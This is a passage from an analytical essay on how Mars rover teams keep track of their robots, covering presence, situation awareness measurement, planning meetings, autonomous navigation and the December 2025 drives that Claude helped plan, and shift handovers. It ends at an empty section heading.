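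"Collective presence" is harder to accept because, although a group can share a plan, it is much less clear that a group can have a feeling beyond those of its members. The phrase makes good sense if it means that each scientist felt present as one of the team. One member said, "We were all there, together, through a robot!"

### Was it presence at all?

Chiappe and Vervaeke did no fieldwork and rely on the ethnographers' interviews and Squyres's account of the mission. The scientists quoted there may be speaking figuratively, as football supporters do when they say "we scored". The team's gestures are not conclusive either, because a scientist could act out an arm movement to solve a problem without feeling that she was on Mars. Chiappe and Vervaeke do have some support from an experiment by Aymerich-Franch and colleagues, in which people felt a humanoid robot's body as their own despite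 having only partial control of it and receiving delayed feedback. This makes the scientists' reports more believable, though the delay in the laboratory was much shorter than the wait until the next sol.

The rover team's slow feedback is a difficulty for the theory, because core-presence normally depends on feedback within about three seconds and the team waited hours or a day. Chiappe and Vervaeke accept this and say that the timescales on Mars were longer. But if core-presence can survive such a wait, slow feedback alone is a poor reason for denying that the team had proto-presence. Their better reason is that proto-presence consists of controlling and sensing a movement, which the scientists never did. Core-presence concerns the action as a whole, which someone can follow from a distance.

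Another objection comes from the writings of one of the model's originators. Waterworth describes presence as the feeling of being in an external world that one can perceive, and contrasts it with attention to imagined worlds, which people experience as inside the head. He and Eva Waterworth also call presence a defining feature of core consciousness (Waterworth and Waterworth). The rover scientists' sense of being on Mars came largely from imagining that they were the rover. By Waterworth's description, they might have been absorbed in their work without being present on Mars.

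The best reply is that the scientists' idea of what was happening on Mars, unlike a daydream, could turn out to be wrong. If they imagined the rover reaching a rock and it had failed to, they would find out from the next downlink. Between downlinks, however, they had no new data from Mars to correct their picture. If Waterworth is right about what presence is, their sense of it should have been strongest when new images arrived and weakest during long gaps, but nobody seems to have asked them whether it was.

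### Feeling present and being right

A team can feel present on Mars and still be wrong about its rover. Suppose a team sends its rover 40 m towards an outcrop and starts the next morning by discussing what "we" can reach from there. If the rover stopped after 15 m, the team may feel present at a place the rover never reached. Nothing would feel wrong, because the drive seems to have succeeded until the data arrive.

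A strong sense of presence is not a reliable sign that people have accurate information, because it can arise for unrelated reasons. *Being there but where* (Triberti, Sapone and Riva, 2025) discusses an experiment by Villani and colleagues in which people reported more presence in a simulated job interview in virtual reality than in a face-to-face simulation that lacked the usual trappings of an interview. The virtual version had social and cultural cues that gave the situation more meaning. Triberti and colleagues argue that meaning, personal expectations and social setting often affect presence more than the equipment does. This fits the rover team well, since its members had poor equipment for creating presence but cared a great deal about Mars.

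Chiappe and Vervaeke give a reason why identifying with the rover might help. In laboratory experiments, people pay more attention to information about themselves and remember it better. If scientists treat the rover's body as their own, they may notice sooner that a slope is too steep for it or that a rock is within its reach. This is plausible, but the experiments did not involve rovers, and the same tendency could bias people's judgement. Someone who feels that "we" will die in the winter has a good reason to hurry towards sunlight, but may find it hard to approve a risky drive by an old rover even when the science justifies the risk. People's sense of the robot's body can also become outdated, for example when a joint stiffens.

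The reasoning can also become circular. Triberti and Riva explain presence as the result of successfully carrying out intentions, and Triberti and colleagues suggest measuring it by how well people perform tasks. If presence is measured by performance, the two will go together whether or not feeling present helps. Testing whether it helps requires measuring how present people feel separately from what they know.

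### Asking questions with known answers

The standard way to measure what operators know is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley developed. In its usual form, the researcher stops a simulation at a moment the operator cannot predict, blanks the screens and asks questions about the situation. The researcher then checks the answers against the simulation's records. The questions cover Endsley's three levels of awareness. For a rover, they might be:

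- Perception: how far away is the nearest large rock?
- Comprehension: does that rock block the planned route?
- Projection: will the rover reach its next stop before the radio link ends?

The researcher can calculate a score for each level and see where awareness fails.

Many experiments use ratings instead. In *SPIRIT* (2026), an experiment on a remotely operated robot arm, 15 participants rated statements such as "I felt capable of anticipating the robot's actions" from 1 to 8. Such ratings measure confidence, so an operator who is wrongly sure that the arm will stop above the table can still give an 8. With SAGAT, the researcher would ask where the arm will stop and mark the answer wrong.

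SAGAT has weaknesses too. Blanking the screens turns it partly into a memory test, so an operator who knows exactly where to look for the rover's tilt may score badly for not remembering the number. Researchers who see awareness as spread across people and instruments would say the test leaves out the instruments. The questions also have to be difficult enough. *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC* (2026) tested people working with a robot in the same room and found that they did better on perception than on comprehension and projection, as Endsley's model would predict. The paper acknowledges, however, that one question was rather easy, and that at another point the robot was close enough for people to hear where it was.

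### Three astronauts and a rover

In the summer of 2013, three astronauts on the International Space Station operated K10, a NASA rover at the Ames Research Center in California. Burns and colleagues describe the test as a rehearsal for astronauts controlling rovers on the Moon from lunar orbit. Chris Cassidy surveyed the test site, Luca Parmitano used the rover to roll out three arms of a simulated radio telescope, and Karen Nyberg photographed the arms to record any flaws. None of them had used K10 before. Each had an hour of training and then worked with the rover for about two hours.

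The astronauts mostly sent the rover short sequences of tasks and watched its progress on an interactive three-dimensional display, while the rover's software kept it from driving into obstacles. They could also step in with single commands. At random times, SAGAT questions appeared on a second laptop, along with a chart for rating workload. Each astronaut maintained all three levels of awareness more than 67% of the time. Workload stayed low, between 1 and 3 on a ten-point scale. After the debriefings, the researchers concluded that the three-dimensional display had contributed a great deal to the astronauts' awareness.

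These results show that people can follow a distant robot well without steering it continuously. But the 67% figure still allows for lapses up to a third of the time, and a lapse just before a hazard could be serious. The study had no comparison group with a plainer display, so the debriefings are the only evidence that the display helped. Awareness fell from the first session to the third as the researchers made the work harder, but each session also had a different astronaut and task, so the fall could have other causes. Nobody measured presence, and the astronauts received feedback far sooner than a Mars team does.

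### Looking at the robot from outside

If becoming the rover were the best way to understand it, a view through the robot's own eyes should serve operators well. Filthaut, Murray-Rust and colleagues (2024), in *Cosmic Troubleshooting*, compared that view with one from outside the robot. The researchers, from Delft University of Technology and the German Aerospace Center (DLR), worked with the controls of Rollin' Justin, a humanoid robot that astronauts have commanded from orbit. The operator gives Justin a goal, such as picking up an object, and the robot plans the movements. Sometimes it cannot find a plan and stays still, and the operator has to work out why. The study covered four common causes:

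- the arms cannot reach the target from where the robot stands
- the head and body face different ways, which confuses someone looking through the head camera
- an obstacle leaves no clear path
- the robot is wrong about where it or an object is

The new interface showed the robot from behind in a virtual copy of its surroundings, as many video games do. In the first experiment, 16 DLR employees used a laptop in person to control a simulated Justin on a simulated Mars. They had to fetch a power cell, install it and return to base. Eight used the robot's own view and eight used the new outside view. Average workload, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 41.0 with the robot's view and 24.5 with the outside view. The outside view also received better ratings for overall experience, and all eight people who used it said that it made them more aware of the situation.

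In the second experiment, held online, two groups of 21 people looked at screenshots of 12 errors, one group with each view, and had to identify the cause of each error and choose what to do. The group with the outside view identified 83% of the causes correctly, compared with 55% for the other group. The improvement was greatest for obstacles and for misaligned heads and bodies, where seeing the whole robot should help most.

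People with the outside view also chose harmful or time-wasting actions half as often (11% against 22%), but this difference might be due to chance. The researchers made four main comparisons, so they required a p-value below 0.0125 (0.05 / 4) for each, and this one was just below 0.045. The evidence that the outside view helped people diagnose errors is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it helped them act well.

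Most of the 16 employees already knew the system, and seven belonged to its development team, so they may have liked the new design for reasons that astronauts would not share. The online participants never operated anything. The researchers did not use SAGAT, but asking people to identify an error's cause is a good test of comprehension because it has a right answer. For a real robot, the software would draw the outside view from the robot's internal model of its surroundings. If the robot had misjudged its position, the view could show the same mistake, and the operator would need camera images to discover it.

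These results count against the idea that an operator understands a robot best from its point of view. One participant described the outside view as immersive and "much more present", so the results do not show that presence is useless. People may feel more present on the simulated Mars when they can see the robot there than when they look out through its head.

### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

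Recent experiments on remote operation have measured presence or awareness, but not both. In *Robust Immersive Bilateral Teleoperation of Beyond-Human-Scale Systems with Enhanced Transparency* (2025), people controlled a machine live using a headset or an ordinary monitor. With the headset, they scored 77% on a questionnaire about feeling the machine's body as their own, against 51% with the monitor, and finished the task in about 25 seconds instead of 45. But the headset also let them change their view by moving their heads, which the monitor did not, so the better view could have caused both the stronger feeling and the faster work.

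*Effects of Locomotion and Viewpoint Control on Immersive Robot Telepresence for Navigation* (Zaman, ElSayed and colleagues, 2026) separated some of these effects. Seventeen people wearing headsets guided a real four-legged robot through a foam-walled maze and photographed symbols along the way. They steered with a joystick or by walking on a treadmill that moves in any direction, and turned the robot's camera with a joystick or by moving their heads. Every participant tried all four combinations.

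| Steering | Turning the camera | Average time through the maze |
|---|---|---|
| Joystick | Head | 178 seconds |
| Treadmill | Head | 214 seconds |
| Joystick | Joystick | 258 seconds |
| Treadmill | Joystick | 282 seconds |

Turning the camera with the head made people faster, reduced their contact with the walls and increased their sense of presence. Zaman and colleagues judged that the treadmill with head control gave the best overall experience, but people performed best with the joystick and head control, which involved less of the body. Part of the advantage of head control may be convenience, because people who used joysticks for both jobs had to keep switching between steering the robot and turning the camera. Participants photographed nearly all the symbols in every condition, so any difference in what they noticed would be hard to detect.

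Kenan, García Cárdenas and colleagues (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of a Collaborative Teleoperation Interface for Multi-Operator Multi-Robot Systems*, measured awareness by interrupting people with questions, as in SAGAT. Eight pairs dealt with a simulated emergency in a nuclear power plant, with one person flying a drone and the other driving a ground robot. Partners answered 91.1% of the questions correctly when they sat together and shared a display of all the cameras, 80.0% when they worked apart with the shared display, and 69.3% when they sat together with separate displays. The shared display seems to have mattered more than being in the same room, but people with separate displays could see only their own robot's camera, so they had less information. Kenan and colleagues did not ask whether anyone felt present in the power plant.

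An experiment on whether presence improves awareness would have to measure both in the same people, and give them the same pictures and controls so that a better view could not explain the result. For a case like Mars, it would also need still pictures, a long delay and a team that plans together. Chiappe and Vervaeke suggest testing their framework with questionnaires in laboratory simulations, since few researchers will have access to a real rover team. They say the questionnaires may need changing to separate the three levels of presence. *Presence, flow, and narrative absorption* uses the same three levels and counts questions about where people feel located as measures of proto-presence. A scientist who says "we are 4 m from the outcrop" would then be reporting proto-presence, which Chiappe and Vervaeke say the team lacks. Researchers would have to decide which answers indicate which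 level before collecting any data, or they could fit almost any result to the theory.

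## Agreeing on a plan and choosing how much to leave to the robot

Many scientists want to use a rover's one arm and one set of wheels, so every planning day the team has to agree on which rock the arm will touch, where the cameras will point and whether to drive away. It also has to decide how closely to specify each action. For example, it can command a drive turn by turn, or give the rover a destination and let the software find a route. Specifying less saves work before the uplink but leaves the team with more to find out afterwards about what the rover did.

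### Opportunity's meeting for sol 47

In early 2004 a reporter for Today watched the Opportunity team plan sol 47. Steve Squyres chaired the meeting, which began at 8:30 a.m. and lasted 45 minutes. Mission managers and the lead scientists for each instrument sat along three sides of a square, facing large screens on the fourth.

The plan had to fit within the rover's working time, the amount of data it could send back and the energy from its solar panels, none of which anyone in the room could change. A program called the Science Activity Planner already held a rough schedule and added up what each observation would use. The schedule was well over the limits, which Squyres preferred because having too many candidate observations meant that none of the rover's time would go to waste.

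The panoramic camera team wanted to observe the sky at midday, watch the moon Phobos cross the Sun and study a rock called Fool's Silver. The Mini-TES team wanted three measurements of the atmosphere. Another group asked for pictures of the magnets the rover carries for studying dust, and the rover team needed pictures of a rock formation for navigation.

The longest discussion was about a "blueberry", a mineral ball about 3 mm across, which the Mössbauer spectrometer team wanted to analyse. Eric Baumgartner, the rover planner on shift, said the arm was precise enough to hit a single one. Squyres asked why they had not chosen a nearby cluster of three. Daniel Rodionov, from the spectrometer team, answered that if the arm missed this berry, it would still land on others. Squyres also worried that the arm had nudged the berry out of place during the previous observations. They moved on without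 settling the question.

The data came to 88 megabits, which was acceptable, but the observations needed far more than the four hours available. The group dropped one of the atmospheric measurements and gave the eclipse second priority. Squyres warned that the midday sky observation would probably be cut next. Then he asked the team leaders in turn whether they were "happy with the plan". One said he was ecstatic, the next claimed to be more than ecstatic, and the meeting broke up in laughter.

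Someone who came only to ask for a picture of the sky would also have learned that the berry might have moved, that time was scarcer than data, and which observation would be dropped first if the plan had to shrink. In Endsley's terms, these are perception, comprehension and projection. Knowing what to drop first is especially useful to the engineers who finish the plan, because they can make a cut without calling the scientists back.

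Squyres's final question was a good way to bring out objections, but it tested whether people accepted the plan, not whether they understood it. A scientist who wrongly believed that the midday observation was safe could have sincerely said yes. It is also harder to object when everyone before you has said they are delighted. To check understanding, a chair could ask someone from another group what the team would cut first.

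Holding such a meeting every planning day takes a lot of time. According to a 2005 mission update in Mars Daily, the team interrupted its talks at a science conference for a couple of hours each day to plan for the two rovers, with people taking part from many places. Remote meetings let scientists go home to their universities, but each group's representatives still had to be free at the same time.

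### Hours that Curiosity's planners could not fill

The rover also loses time when the team cannot prepare commands fast enough. Gaines, Doran and colleagues, in *A Case Study of Productivity Challenges in Mars Science Laboratory Operations*, measured this loss in Curiosity's campaigns at Pahrump Hills, Artist's Drive and Marias Pass. At Marias Pass, the rover explored a place where two rock formations meet. The researchers classified every sol by what it contributed to its campaign.

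| What happened on the sol | Pahrump Hills | Artist's Drive | Marias Pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct progress on the campaign | 8 | 13 | 14 |
| Unexpected extra driving, often because a drive had stopped early | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Little progress, because the team had no data from after a drive | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Campaign work postponed to deal with a new issue | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Very little activity, because planners ran out of time | 1 | 0 | 2 |
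| Total | 19 | 24 | 24 |

The robot made direct progress on only 35 of the 67 sols, and the extra drives were concentrated in the two campaigns on difficult ground. Over the whole mission, late data limited the team's planning on 41% of sols.

The rover itself could have done more. From its unused energy and the time its computer spent awake without doing anything productive, Gaines and colleagues estimated that it had room for another 72 hours of campaign work at Pahrump Hills, 62 at Artist's Drive and 69 at Marias Pass. That is about three hours per sol:

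(72 + 62 + 69) / 67 = 3.0 hours

This was partly because planners had no time to write and check more commands. They scheduled an average of 635 minutes of computer time when planning one sol at a time, but only 541 minutes per sol, 15% less, when they had to plan three sols in one shift. Planners also tended to overestimate how long activities would take, so the rover often finished early and sat idle through the spare time they had added.

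On sol 47, Opportunity's scientists had too many requests for the time available. Curiosity's planners often had the opposite problem, and a longer list of requests would not have helped them. Operators told Gaines and colleagues that they worked fastest when they could follow the week-ahead team's skeleton plan. If new data made them change course, they might have to start from scratch. Their suggestions included a way to record the intent behind an activity, full-time staff working in one place, and letting the rover add activities by itself when it had energy and time to spare. One cautioned that any measure of productivity should account for how long the team could keep up the pace.

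The spare hours are an estimate of capacity, and more activity does not always mean better science. Team members found Pahrump Hills the most satisfying of the three campaigns, although it had the smallest share of productive sols (42%, against 54% and 58%). They had a clear long-term plan for it and used a method that field geologists call a walkabout. The rover first surveyed the whole area, and the scientists then chose the best places for a second, closer visit. A walkabout can take longer, but it gives people weeks to think about what they have seen before they use the rover's slower instruments, a benefit that the share of productive sols does not measure.

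### Intentions that form during the discussion

For the rover to fill its own spare time, the team would have to tell it what they want. This is hard because scientists often do not know exactly what they want when planning begins. Chan, Argueta and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Computer Interaction Glow Up*, conducted about ten hours of interviews with ten people who worked on Curiosity, six of whom had also worked on Perseverance. The researchers sorted what people said into categories, and kept a category only if it fitted at least three people's experience.

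They found that scientists' intentions took shape gradually. Scientists start with a rough idea of what they might observe and what resources they will have, then refine it as new data arrive, engineers work out what is feasible, and they compare possible plans. Suppose a geologist asks for a drive to a ledge, and the engineers tell her it would take the whole afternoon. Forced to choose, she realises that she mainly wants to know whether the ledge is the same colour as the rock beside the rover, and that a picture from the current position would tell her. An autonomous rover given her first request could have carried it out perfectly and spent the afternoon on a drive she didn't need.

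Chan and colleagues argue that researchers in automatic planning often wrongly assume that people can state their intentions fully in advance. They would prefer a system that helps people work out their intentions over several rounds. A long delay makes this difficult. For the rover to make choices while out of contact, the team has to say beforehand what it should do in each situation it might meet. With only three uncertainties, such as whether the drive finishes, the battery is full and the target is visible, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 cases.

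The interviews also showed how much the team relied on people who explained scientists and engineers to each other. One interviewee said, "We struggle with the science to engineering communication." The mission did not create some of these jobs until months after operations began, when the need became obvious. But seven of the ten interviewees had held such jobs, so they were likely to consider coordination important.

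A later study of the Perseverance team relied less on people's memories. Chan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Skills for Hard Missions*, watched planning for five sols, about two years after the rover began work. Five researchers, working in pairs, wrote down what people in key coordinating roles said to their colleagues during the daily and longer-term planning. They recorded 1,085 items from about 45 people, discarded roughly 500 as irrelevant, and sorted the remaining 585 into 19 kinds of behaviour, which they arranged in four groups:

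- keeping the discussion within its limits and deadlines, for example by narrowing the options or checking that someone had made a change correctly (39%)
- helping people from different disciplines understand one another (23%)
- attending to feelings, for example by acknowledging an opinion or airing a disagreement (20%)
- filling gaps in people's knowledge, for example by explaining yesterday's decision or how an algorithm works (19%)

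In the interviews, helping the disciplines understand one another had been the largest group, with 40% of the quotations. Its share fell to 23% partly because the researchers moved two behaviours, worth about 11 percentage points, into the new group about feelings. The rest of the fall may reflect a difference between what people remember and what they do. Someone looking back on the job may recall a difficult negotiation better than the dozens of times they reminded colleagues of the deadline.

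The observers did not measure whether any of these behaviours improved the plan or what people knew, so the percentages only show how the team spent its conversation. They noticed that people clarified objectives mostly when something was uncertain, and pushed for efficiency mostly when a deadline was close. If both happen constantly in one meeting, Chan and colleagues suggest splitting it in two, so that everyone understands the rover's condition and the day's aims before comparing options. They acknowledge that a small group deciding for everyone might be quicker, but think its decisions could be worse.

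### Detailed commands or autonomous navigation

Driving is easier to delegate than science because the team can state the goal as a place on a map. On Perseverance, planners choose how much freedom the rover has for each part of a drive. Maimone, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Roving on the Edge*, give the distance driven in each mode up to December 2025:

| Mode | What the rover does | Share of distance | Longest in one sol |
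|---|---|---|---|
| Unguarded | Follows the path sent from Earth without acting on its own hazard checks | 23% | 93 m |
| Guarded | Follows the path sent from Earth but stops if it detects an obstacle | 0.6% | 39 m |
| Avoid all | Finds its own way round obstacles and areas that planners have ruled out | 75% | 403 m |

Maimone and colleagues also write that more than 90% of the driving was autonomous, which does not match the 75% in their figures. The larger number probably includes stretches where the software assessed the ground while the rover followed a path from Earth. A technical paper quoted in IFLScience's *NASA Releases Video of Perseverance Rover's Record-Breaking Drive on Mars* supports this reading, since it reports that the rover used its navigation software "to evaluate the terrain" for about 90% of the distance. The 75% figure is the better measure of how often the rover was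 free to choose its path. It is still far higher than for Spirit and Opportunity, which used autonomous navigation for about 5% of their distance, according to Universe Today's *The Perseverance Rover Reaches Another Milestone*.

Autonomous navigation mainly lets the rover drive farther in a sol. People cannot safely plan a detailed path over ground they have not seen, but the rover takes new pictures as it moves. Its software ranks about 1,700 possible paths, then checks the most promising ones closely for collisions until it finds a safe one. Curiosity's autonomous driving was slow because it had to stop while its software did this kind of work. Perseverance has a second computer for processing images, and Ono, who worked on the software, explains in *Perseverance Smashes Autonomous Driving Record on Mars* (2026) that the rover can usually keep moving on easy ground. On 19 June 2025, Perseverance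 drove 411.7 m in about 4 hours 24 minutes, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Breaks Own Rover-Driving Record* (2025).

Perseverance drove at similar speeds with both methods, averaging 93 m per hour when it found its own way and 82 m per hour when it followed a path sent from Earth without guarding. The averages are not a fair comparison of the two methods, because planners chose them for different kinds of ground.

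Driving faster also does not shorten the scientists' work. In *Tracks Along the Longest Drive on Another World* (Verma, 2026), JPL's chief engineer for robotic operations describes how Perseverance came within about 200 m of the distance record on sol 1947. The rover could have covered that distance in a single autonomous drive, but the team made short drives to study interesting rocks there, and it did not pass the record until sol 2006, on 11 October 2026.

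### When the planners know better than the software

The software judges the shape of the ground much better than its softness. When Perseverance climbed out of Jezero Crater, planners expected a slope called Summerland Trail to be easy. It was moderately steep and looked like ground that rovers had crossed before. But the surface was loose, and many drives ended early because the wheels slipped too much. Slip is the share of the wheels' motion that does not move the rover:

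slip = 1 − (distance moved / distance the wheels rolled)

At Midtoya, slip exceeded 94%, so 10 m of wheel motion moved the rover less than 60 cm. The scientists gave up on reaching the rock they wanted there. At Summerland Trail, planners noticed rocks poking through the soil on the northern side and guessed that the ground was firmer there. They drove the rover across backwards, at an angle to the slope, and it reached the top. People may have further reasons to choose the path themselves when a rover's wheels are damaged.

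The rover measures slip by visual odometry, which tracks features in successive pictures to measure how far it has actually moved. This succeeded 99.83% of the time over the mission. But near the top of the crater rim, the rover came to a 75 m stretch with too few features for the software to track. Thirty-four of the mission's failures (42%) happened there. On the first two drives, the rover stopped because it could no longer detect whether it was moving.

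For the third drive, on sol 1347, the planners replaced the protection that had stopped the rover with a check that required visual odometry to succeed only once every 20 m. They chose 20 m because, according to its mechanical specifications, the rover could still free itself after turning its wheels for that distance without moving forward. The ground had also proved firm on the earlier drives. Visual odometry kept failing for the first 26 m, then recovered when the rover reached ground with more features.

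The planners accepted a long stretch in which neither they nor the rover would be tracking its progress, but they limited the possible harm to what the hardware could survive. They relied on the strength of the rover and the firmness of the soil, which the navigation software did not take into account. If they had switched off the protection only because it kept interrupting drives, they would have had no reason to think the next failure would be harmless.

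### Finding out what the robot did and why

A drive that follows a detailed path is fairly easy to check afterwards, because the team knows where the rover should have gone and can look for the point where it left the path. If the rover chose its own way, the team may find it parked several metres from where they expected, with no sign of anything wrong. They then have to work out whether the rover avoided a real rock, mistook a shadow for one, or found an easier path.

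*Autonomy and Common Ground in Human-Robot Interaction* (Stubbs, Hinds and Wettergreen, 2007) examines how this kind of uncertainty changes with a robot's autonomy. "Common ground" means the knowledge that partners need to share to work together. The paper reports a field study in which scientists in the United States directed a robot called Zoë as it looked for signs of life in Chile's Atacama desert. When Zoë had little autonomy, the scientists' misunderstandings mostly came from missing context, such as what the robot's surroundings were like. When it had more autonomy, they had more trouble understanding its decisions.

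This suggests that more autonomy changes what the team needs to see, and that more pictures of the landscape will not be enough. To understand a detour, planners also need to know how the software assessed the ground and which other paths it evaluated. The Atacama researchers observed only one project, and other things could have changed along with the level of autonomy, so their result is better evidence of what to look for than of how large the effect will be elsewhere.

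Perseverance's team limits its uncertainty in advance by marking where the rover may go. NASA's *Mapping Perseverance's Route With AI* shows these "keep-in zones" as boxes on an orbital image, and the navigation software may choose paths only inside them. Planners can also draw keep-out zones around places to avoid. Both kinds of zone let planners apply knowledge the software lacks, such as that a smooth patch is probably deep sand. Planners also control how much they delegate by setting the width of the keep-in zone. A narrow strip leaves the rover almost no choice, while a wide area lets it make long detours that the team will have to explain later.

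A zone on a map protects the rover only if the rover can locate itself accurately on it. Errors in its estimated position build up as it drives. If the error were 2% of the distance driven, for instance, the estimate would be off by 8 m after 400 m, and the rover could enter a sand patch while its software placed it outside. Until recently, people on Earth had to correct the position by matching the rover's pictures to orbital ones.

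On 2 February 2026, Perseverance did this by itself after a 159 m drive. It took five pairs of pictures, turned them into an overhead view and compared that with an orbital map the team had already sent up. The processor that does the matching has unreliable memory, so the rover runs the program more than once and accepts a position only if two results agree, normally to within 10 cm. The first run failed, but the next two gave identical answers, and the rover updated its position. Requiring two results to agree is good protection against random memory errors, but it would not reveal a mistake in the map, which would affect every run in the same way.

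After a drive, planners can replay it in a program called Caspian to understand what happened. JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance's AI-Planned Drive on Mars* shows the replay of the drive on 10 December 2025. The replay includes a model of the ground built from data the rover collected on the way. Black lines in front of the rover show the paths the software was evaluating at each moment, and pale blue lines show where the wheels went. If the rover turned left, a planner can see whether the software had a clear path to the right and whether it had recorded an obstacle there. The scientists in the Atacama lacked this kind of information. Because the replay is available only after the drive, it can help planners avoid a bad choice only in later plans. Planners also need the original pictures to tell whether an obstacle in the model was real.

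### The drives of 8 and 10 December 2025

The replay comes from one of two drives for which generative AI planned most of the route. People normally plan routes by placing waypoints, usually no more than 100 m apart, where the rover takes up a new set of instructions. According to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), engineers used Anthropic's Claude, a model that can analyse images. It identified bedrock, boulder fields, sand ripples and other features from orbital pictures and slope measurements, then produced a continuous path with waypoints. Perseverance drove 210 m on 8 December and 246 m on 10 December.

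Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* describes the method in more detail. The engineers first gave the model data and guidance from years of driving the rover. The model built the path from ten-metre segments, checked its draft for faults, revised the waypoints, and wrote the commands in the language rover planners use.

The people and programs involved made different decisions:

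| Decision | Made by |
|---|---|
| The first stretch of the route on 10 December | Rover drivers, using pictures from the rover |
| The waypoints after that | The generative AI, using orbital pictures and slope data |
| Corrections to the AI's route | Rover drivers, after reviewing it |
| The exact path towards each waypoint | The rover's navigation software, within the keep-in zones |

JPL's release overstates what the AI did alone when it describes the route as planned "without the input of human route planners". NASA's map marks the first stretch as the drivers' work. Anthropic also reports that drivers changed the route at a narrow corridor between sand ripples, because ground-level pictures showed the ripples more clearly. The model had not seen those pictures. This is hard to reconcile with JPL's statement that the AI used the same imagery and data as human planners, who normally work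 with both orbital and ground views.

Before the uplink, engineers also ran the commands through a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables. This tested whether the commands would work with the flight software, where they would take the rover and whether it would meet any predictable hazards. Checking this many variables can still miss a hazard, because a simulation tests a drive only on the terrain it models. If it models a slope with firm soil and the real soil is loose, every variable can look normal. The drivers' review, a different kind of check, found something that the AI could not have seen from orbit.

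Both drives succeeded, but two drives are weak evidence that the AI chooses routes as well as people do, especially with no human-planned route over the same ground for comparison. The rover's own software could also have steered round an obstacle that the AI had missed. NASA's map shows the planned and actual paths together, so a planner can see where the rover had to leave the AI's route. Caspian can then help explain the departure, but it shows only the choices of the software on the rover, not why the AI put a waypoint where it did.

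According to Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the result, the engineers expect the method to halve the time needed to plan a route. The actual saving will depend on how much time people spend checking. If a driver has to inspect every ripple in the ground pictures before approving the route, much of the original work remains. Drivers could save more time by examining only the doubtful places, but then someone or something has to identify those places reliably.

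Generative AI does not seem to have become routine in the work since then. On 12 October 2026, ten months after the two drives, Verma wrote that the team was still exploring whether generative AI could propose ways to steer the navigation software along the many legs of a longer route.

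## Keeping knowledge through shifts, departures and new software

Different people decide on a rover's plan, turn it into commands and read the results, so they constantly have to pass on what they know. The team can lose track of the rover at any of these handoffs, even if all the data are stored. On a mission that lasts for decades, the team can also lose knowledge when people leave or new software replaces old.

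### Handing over a rover

In the first three months after landing, the Spirit and Opportunity teams needed about 18 hours and three shifts to turn one sol's data into the next sol's commands. Parke and Mishkin (2005) explain in *Best Practices in Shift Handover Communication* how the mission arranged its handovers and why its managers worried about them. Misunderstandings at a shift handover helped cause the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform, which killed 167 people, and a 1991 airliner crash in Texas that killed 14. In one study of American air traffic control, a quarter of operational errors happened within 15 minutes of one controller taking over from another. If controllers stay at their posts for two hours, the first 15 minutes are 12.5% of that time, so errors are twice as common then as they would be if spread evenly.

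Parke and Mishkin trace handover errors to differences between the two workers' mental models, meaning their ideas of what is going on and why. Suppose a rover's drive ends after 22 m because its wheels are slipping in sand, and the outgoing engineer writes "drive ended at 22 m". The incoming engineer assumes a rock was in the way and plans a detour over smoother ground, where the sand is deeper. A better note would give the suspected cause, the evidence for it and what the team intended to do next.

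People should therefore hand over face to face, so the newcomer can ask questions and repeat the situation in their own words, with a written checklist to help them remember the important points. In aircraft maintenance, this combination led to fewer errors than written notes plus a supervisor relaying what the outgoing worker said. Two nursing studies found that describing problems, hypotheses and intentions gave the next shift a more accurate picture than listing events. This is good evidence for the general advice, but it comes from other industries, and the paper gives no count of handover errors on the rover mission. Parke had also advised the mission on its handovers before landing, so she was partly assessing her own recommendations.

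The mission handled each change of shift differently:

| Handover | Method |
|---|---|
| From the first shift, which read the downlink, to the second, which began the new plan | A face-to-face briefing, followed by a science planning meeting that most of both shifts attended |
| From the second shift to the third, which finished the commands | An hour-long meeting in which both shifts reviewed the checked plan |
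| From the third shift to the next day's first | An online report on the sol's plan, the details of the sequence and anything else the next shift should know |

About 66 people attended the two-hour science meeting. The second shift heard the rover's condition described twice, and the first shift went home knowing what the rover would probably do next and why, which helped them interpret the next downlink. The handover to the third shift was riskier because it came shortly before the uplink, but it also let people who had not written the plan look at it.

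The online report came from Mars Pathfinder, a smaller mission in 1997, where it was the only contact between the two shifts for nearly two months. Parke and Mishkin say it worked very well. The rover mission's managers still wanted people to meet. They rejected an early schedule with no overlap between the third and first shifts, and placed key staff so that someone could always hand over in person.

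Parke and Mishkin also provide a checklist of 22 questions for designing handovers. Its questions include whether both workers know they are equally responsible for the handover, and whether people allow more time when conditions are abnormal, when someone is new, or when someone has been away for a few days. They also recommend staggering days off so that a whole team does not return at once.

### What Mars time did to the staff

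The shifts also ran on Mars time, so each person's working hours moved around the clock about every 36 days. Before landing, managers scored Mars time against an ordinary Earth schedule. In *Choosing Mars-Time*, Bass, Wales and Shalin (2004) list weights totalling 1,000 points, including 400 for achieving the full scientific return and 100 each for staff morale and other human factors. Mars time scored better on commanding the rover every sol and responding to problems, but worse on how long people could keep it up. According to the study, people could work Mars time continuously for only about 30 sols. Fatigue advisers recommended at most four shifts in a row, followed by several days off.

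Scientists who had moved to Pasadena for the mission generally coped better than local staff, who still had families to look after and other meetings to attend. One local team member walked into a wall after a series of shifts and was injured. Another reported falling asleep at the entrance to a freeway. Bass and colleagues note that such incidents also happen in other jobs with long or overnight shifts.

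Days off reduced fatigue but made it harder to keep up with the mission. People lost track of Mars time while they were away and had trouble working out when their next shift began. Managers emailed the schedules, so anyone who missed an update could arrive at the wrong hour. The handover checklist also calls for a longer briefing when someone returns from a break.

Mars time helped the team follow what the rover was doing at the time, although Bass and colleagues leave open whether operators always need to know this. The teams moved to Earth hours after about 90 sols. By then, better software, training and experience had cut planning from 19 hours to an average of 8, so one shift could complete a plan without a handover. At first, Opportunity's scientists kept postponing decisions in the hope of fresh data. Later they accepted more general plans covering several sols, but they returned to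 near-Mars time when the rover found something especially interesting.

Bass and colleagues suggest that future missions could avoid most Mars-time work by training people for both downlink and uplink. Staff could then keep regular Earth hours and do whichever job was due. The rover mission did not have time to train everyone this way before landing, but a mission lasting a year or more should have time.

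### Nine months with a team at Saturn

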